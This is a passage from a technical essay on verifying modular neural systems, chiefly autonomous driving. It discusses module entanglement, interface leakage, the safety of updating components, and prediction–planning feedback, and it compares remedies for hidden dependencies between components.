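A network can also fail to divide the work the way its diagram shows. *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie, 2022) reports on about 20,000 models trained on artificial tasks. Each task mixed between 2 and 32 rules, such as different weighted sums of two numbers, and each modular network had one module per rule. The networks performed best when the researchers assigned each rule to its own module by hand. When the networks had to learn the assignment, some modules went unused while others handled several rules, and this got worse with more rules. Giving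 the rule directly to the part of the network that chose between modules helped only slightly.

An engineer who wrote a contract for "the module that handles rule 3" might therefore find that no such module exists. These tasks are much simpler than driving, and driving systems often also train each module on its own labels, which should help it specialize.

Research on autonomous driving also suggests that jointly trained modules can become entangled. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a review, warns that a system can look modular while training signals from the planner reshape the representations in its perception module. In *DriveMamba* (2026), enlarging part of a jointly trained system improved planning but slightly reduced perception accuracy. The paper suggests that the model learns perception suited to planning. *MAP* (2025) reports that disabling the outputs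 of several modules in an existing system hardly affected its planning, so a contract for one of those modules could be true and contribute nothing to safety.

Even modules with identical designs may not be interchangeable. *R3L* (2024) found that networks trained from different random starting points develop different internal representations, so an encoder from one doesn't work with a controller from another. *MIND-Stack* (2025) makes modules exchangeable by connecting them with physical variables, such as the vehicle's position and heading error. But it still trains the modules through these variables, and a distance in metres can carry hidden information, as the brake-light example shows.

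*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) identifies two features of an interface that encourage leakage. Its format may be more expressive than the labels require, such as a continuous number for a yes-or-no concept. Or its variables may omit something the task needs, such as the brake lights in the example above, so the network encodes it in the other variables. A better interface would include a variable for the brake lights and round the distance to the precision the controller needs. However, strict limits on what passes through an interface can substantially reduce accuracy.

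### Updating one component

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley et al., 2015) describes entanglement as "changing anything changes everything". When engineers retrain one part, the parts downstream receive different inputs. The proof still holds if the new part's contract refines the old one, but better average accuracy doesn't guarantee this. A retrained network might reduce its average position error from 30 to 20 centimetres and still exceed a 50-centimetre limit in rain, even though the old network stayed within it.

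Removing an error can also cause harm. Suppose a network always estimates an aircraft's position as 3 metres too far left, and a learned controller has adapted by adding 3 metres. If retraining removes the bias, the same correction puts the aircraft 3 metres too far right. The controller's contract should have listed the bias as an assumption, but nobody may have known that the controller depended on it.

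The most direct remedy is to retrain everything downstream, which is slow. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2026) tested a faster one on an end-to-end driving system. After an update to the perception model, it trained a small adapter to translate the model's new internal representation into the one the driving policy expected. This took 0.91 hours instead of 22.18, avoided 70,000 steps of further driving, and performed nearly as well as full retraining.

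An adapter restores the old inputs only approximately, which isn't enough for every task. *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* (2025) used a similar method to combine encoders and controllers from different policies, and the method worked less well on a simulated moon landing. The paper suggests that even a small mismatch can send the lander off course and make it crash. Engineers would still need to show that the new perception model and its adapter together meet the old contract.

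*Bounded Coupled AI Learning Dynamics in Tri-Hierarchical Drone Swarms* (Bychkov, 2026) proposes contracts with a margin for such changes. A contract's margin is the distance from the current parameters to the nearest setting that would violate it. An update smaller than every contract's margin can't violate any contract, and it reduces each margin by at most the size of the update. If the smallest margin is 0.5 and each update is at most 0.1, the first four updates are certain to be safe. The smallest margin could then be as low as 0.1, so engineers would have to measure it again before the fifth.

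Bychkov applies a similar argument to drones that learn as they fly and a coordinator that learns more slowly from the drones' internal representations. Suppose each drone's weights move by at most 0.0005 per step, a change in the weights changes the representation by at most twice as much, and the coordinator updates every 100 steps. The representation can then drift by at most 0.1 between the coordinator's updates. An engineer can use this relation to set a limit on how fast the drones learn.

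The arithmetic is sound, but the margin is hard to measure. Finding the nearest parameters that violate a contract is at least as hard as verifying the network, and calculating drift requires reliable bounds on how sharply each part responds. Bychkov illustrates the method with numerical examples, not with a working swarm. Parameter distance is also a poor measure for a network retrained from scratch, because its weights may be completely different even when its outputs are nearly the same.

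A margin on outputs would fit perception contracts better. If a contract allows errors of 50 centimetres and the old network provably stays within 30, any new network whose estimates always differ from the old ones by at most 20 centimetres also meets the contract. Comparing two networks doesn't require labelled images, so engineers can test this on all the footage they have, although the tests only cover the kinds of images in that footage.

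### Predictions that depend on the plan

A typical driving system predicts where other road users will go and then plans a path around them. The proof must assume that they will stay within the predicted region whatever the car does. But other drivers react to the car, so the prediction and the plan depend on each other.

Suppose a predictor learns from recordings of people who change lanes only when the driver behind has left room. In the data, the driver behind lets the other car in 99% of the time. A planner that treats this as the effect of changing lanes will cut in front of drivers who do not intend to slow down, because the prediction was accurate only for the lane changes that people chose to make. A predictor that ignores reactions altogether may instead predict that nobody will ever make room, and then the car never changes lanes.

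Economists call a version of this problem the Lucas critique. As *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes it, a policy based on an estimated model can fail when people adapt to the policy.

Making the prediction depend on the plan doesn't always make the proof valid. Suppose two automated cars meet at a narrow bridge. "I go and the other waits" is a consistent plan and prediction, and so is "I wait and the other goes". If both cars choose the first, they collide, even though each car's plan would be safe if its prediction were true. Each car's guarantee relies on the other's behaviour at the same moment, so the delay that makes circular reasoning sound is missing. A priority rule or an exchange of messages could supply that delay.

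Recorded drives can't show how well a system handles people's reactions to a new plan, since the people in the recordings never respond to it. To test this, engineers have to carry out the plan, either on the road or in a simulator whose drivers react realistically.

Researchers have brought prediction and planning closer together, mainly to improve driving performance. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) says researchers moved to joint training because separate modules are inefficient and errors spread between them. In *Perception in Plan* (2025), the system looks at the scene again for each point of a candidate path. This worked better than processing all the points at once, but it makes even the perception module's contract depend on the plan. But in *Fully Unified Motion Planning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), simply combining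 prediction and planning reduced performance, and the system needed further modules to handle the differences between the two tasks.

### Choosing a remedy

Engineers who find a hidden dependence can remove it, state it in a contract, watch for it, or give up the boundary between the components.

| Remedy | Effect on the proof | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the interface | Downstream parts keep the inputs for which their guarantees hold | Upstream parts can't pass on new kinds of information |
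| Make contracts conditional on the plan | The prediction covers other people's reactions | Each kind of plan needs its own evidence |
| Add variables to the interface | The contracts state the dependence | There are more cases to check and more room for leakage |
| Check the premises at run time | The system can react when a premise fails | It needs a safe fallback, and the check may miss failures |
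| Merge the components | The proof needs no contract between them | State explosion returns, and every update affects the whole |

Freezing works best when only a few outputs matter for safety. In Bychkov's design, the outputs that handle danger depend only on weights that never change, so the same input always produces the same response, however much the rest of the drone learns. But the parts that learn still influence where the drone flies, and therefore which inputs it receives.

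Contracts conditional on the plan also need to account for how the planner chooses. Suppose a planner chooses among 20 manoeuvres, and the prediction for each fails with probability at most 1%. The planner might choose the manoeuvre whose prediction is about to fail, so by the union bound, the prediction for the chosen manoeuvre could fail with probability up to 20%. Reducing this bound to 1% requires each prediction to fail with probability at most 0.05%. Showing that with 99.9% confidence takes about 13,800 tests without a failure for each manoeuvre, compared with about 690 for the original 1% limit.

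Adding variables to an interface doesn't always make a system safer. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) found that compressing the perception module's output before it reached the planner made driving substantially more robust. An interface should therefore contain little beyond the variables that the proof needs.

For the braking car whose camera tips downward, that means adding the camera's tilt. The controller then guarantees that braking never tilts the camera by more than, say, 3 degrees, and the classifier guarantees correct labels at any tilt up to that angle. Engineers can check both claims separately, though they need test images at every tilt in that range. If they can't find a few variables that capture the dependence, they may have to merge the camera, classifier and controller into one component, with a single contract from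 the car's state to its braking command.
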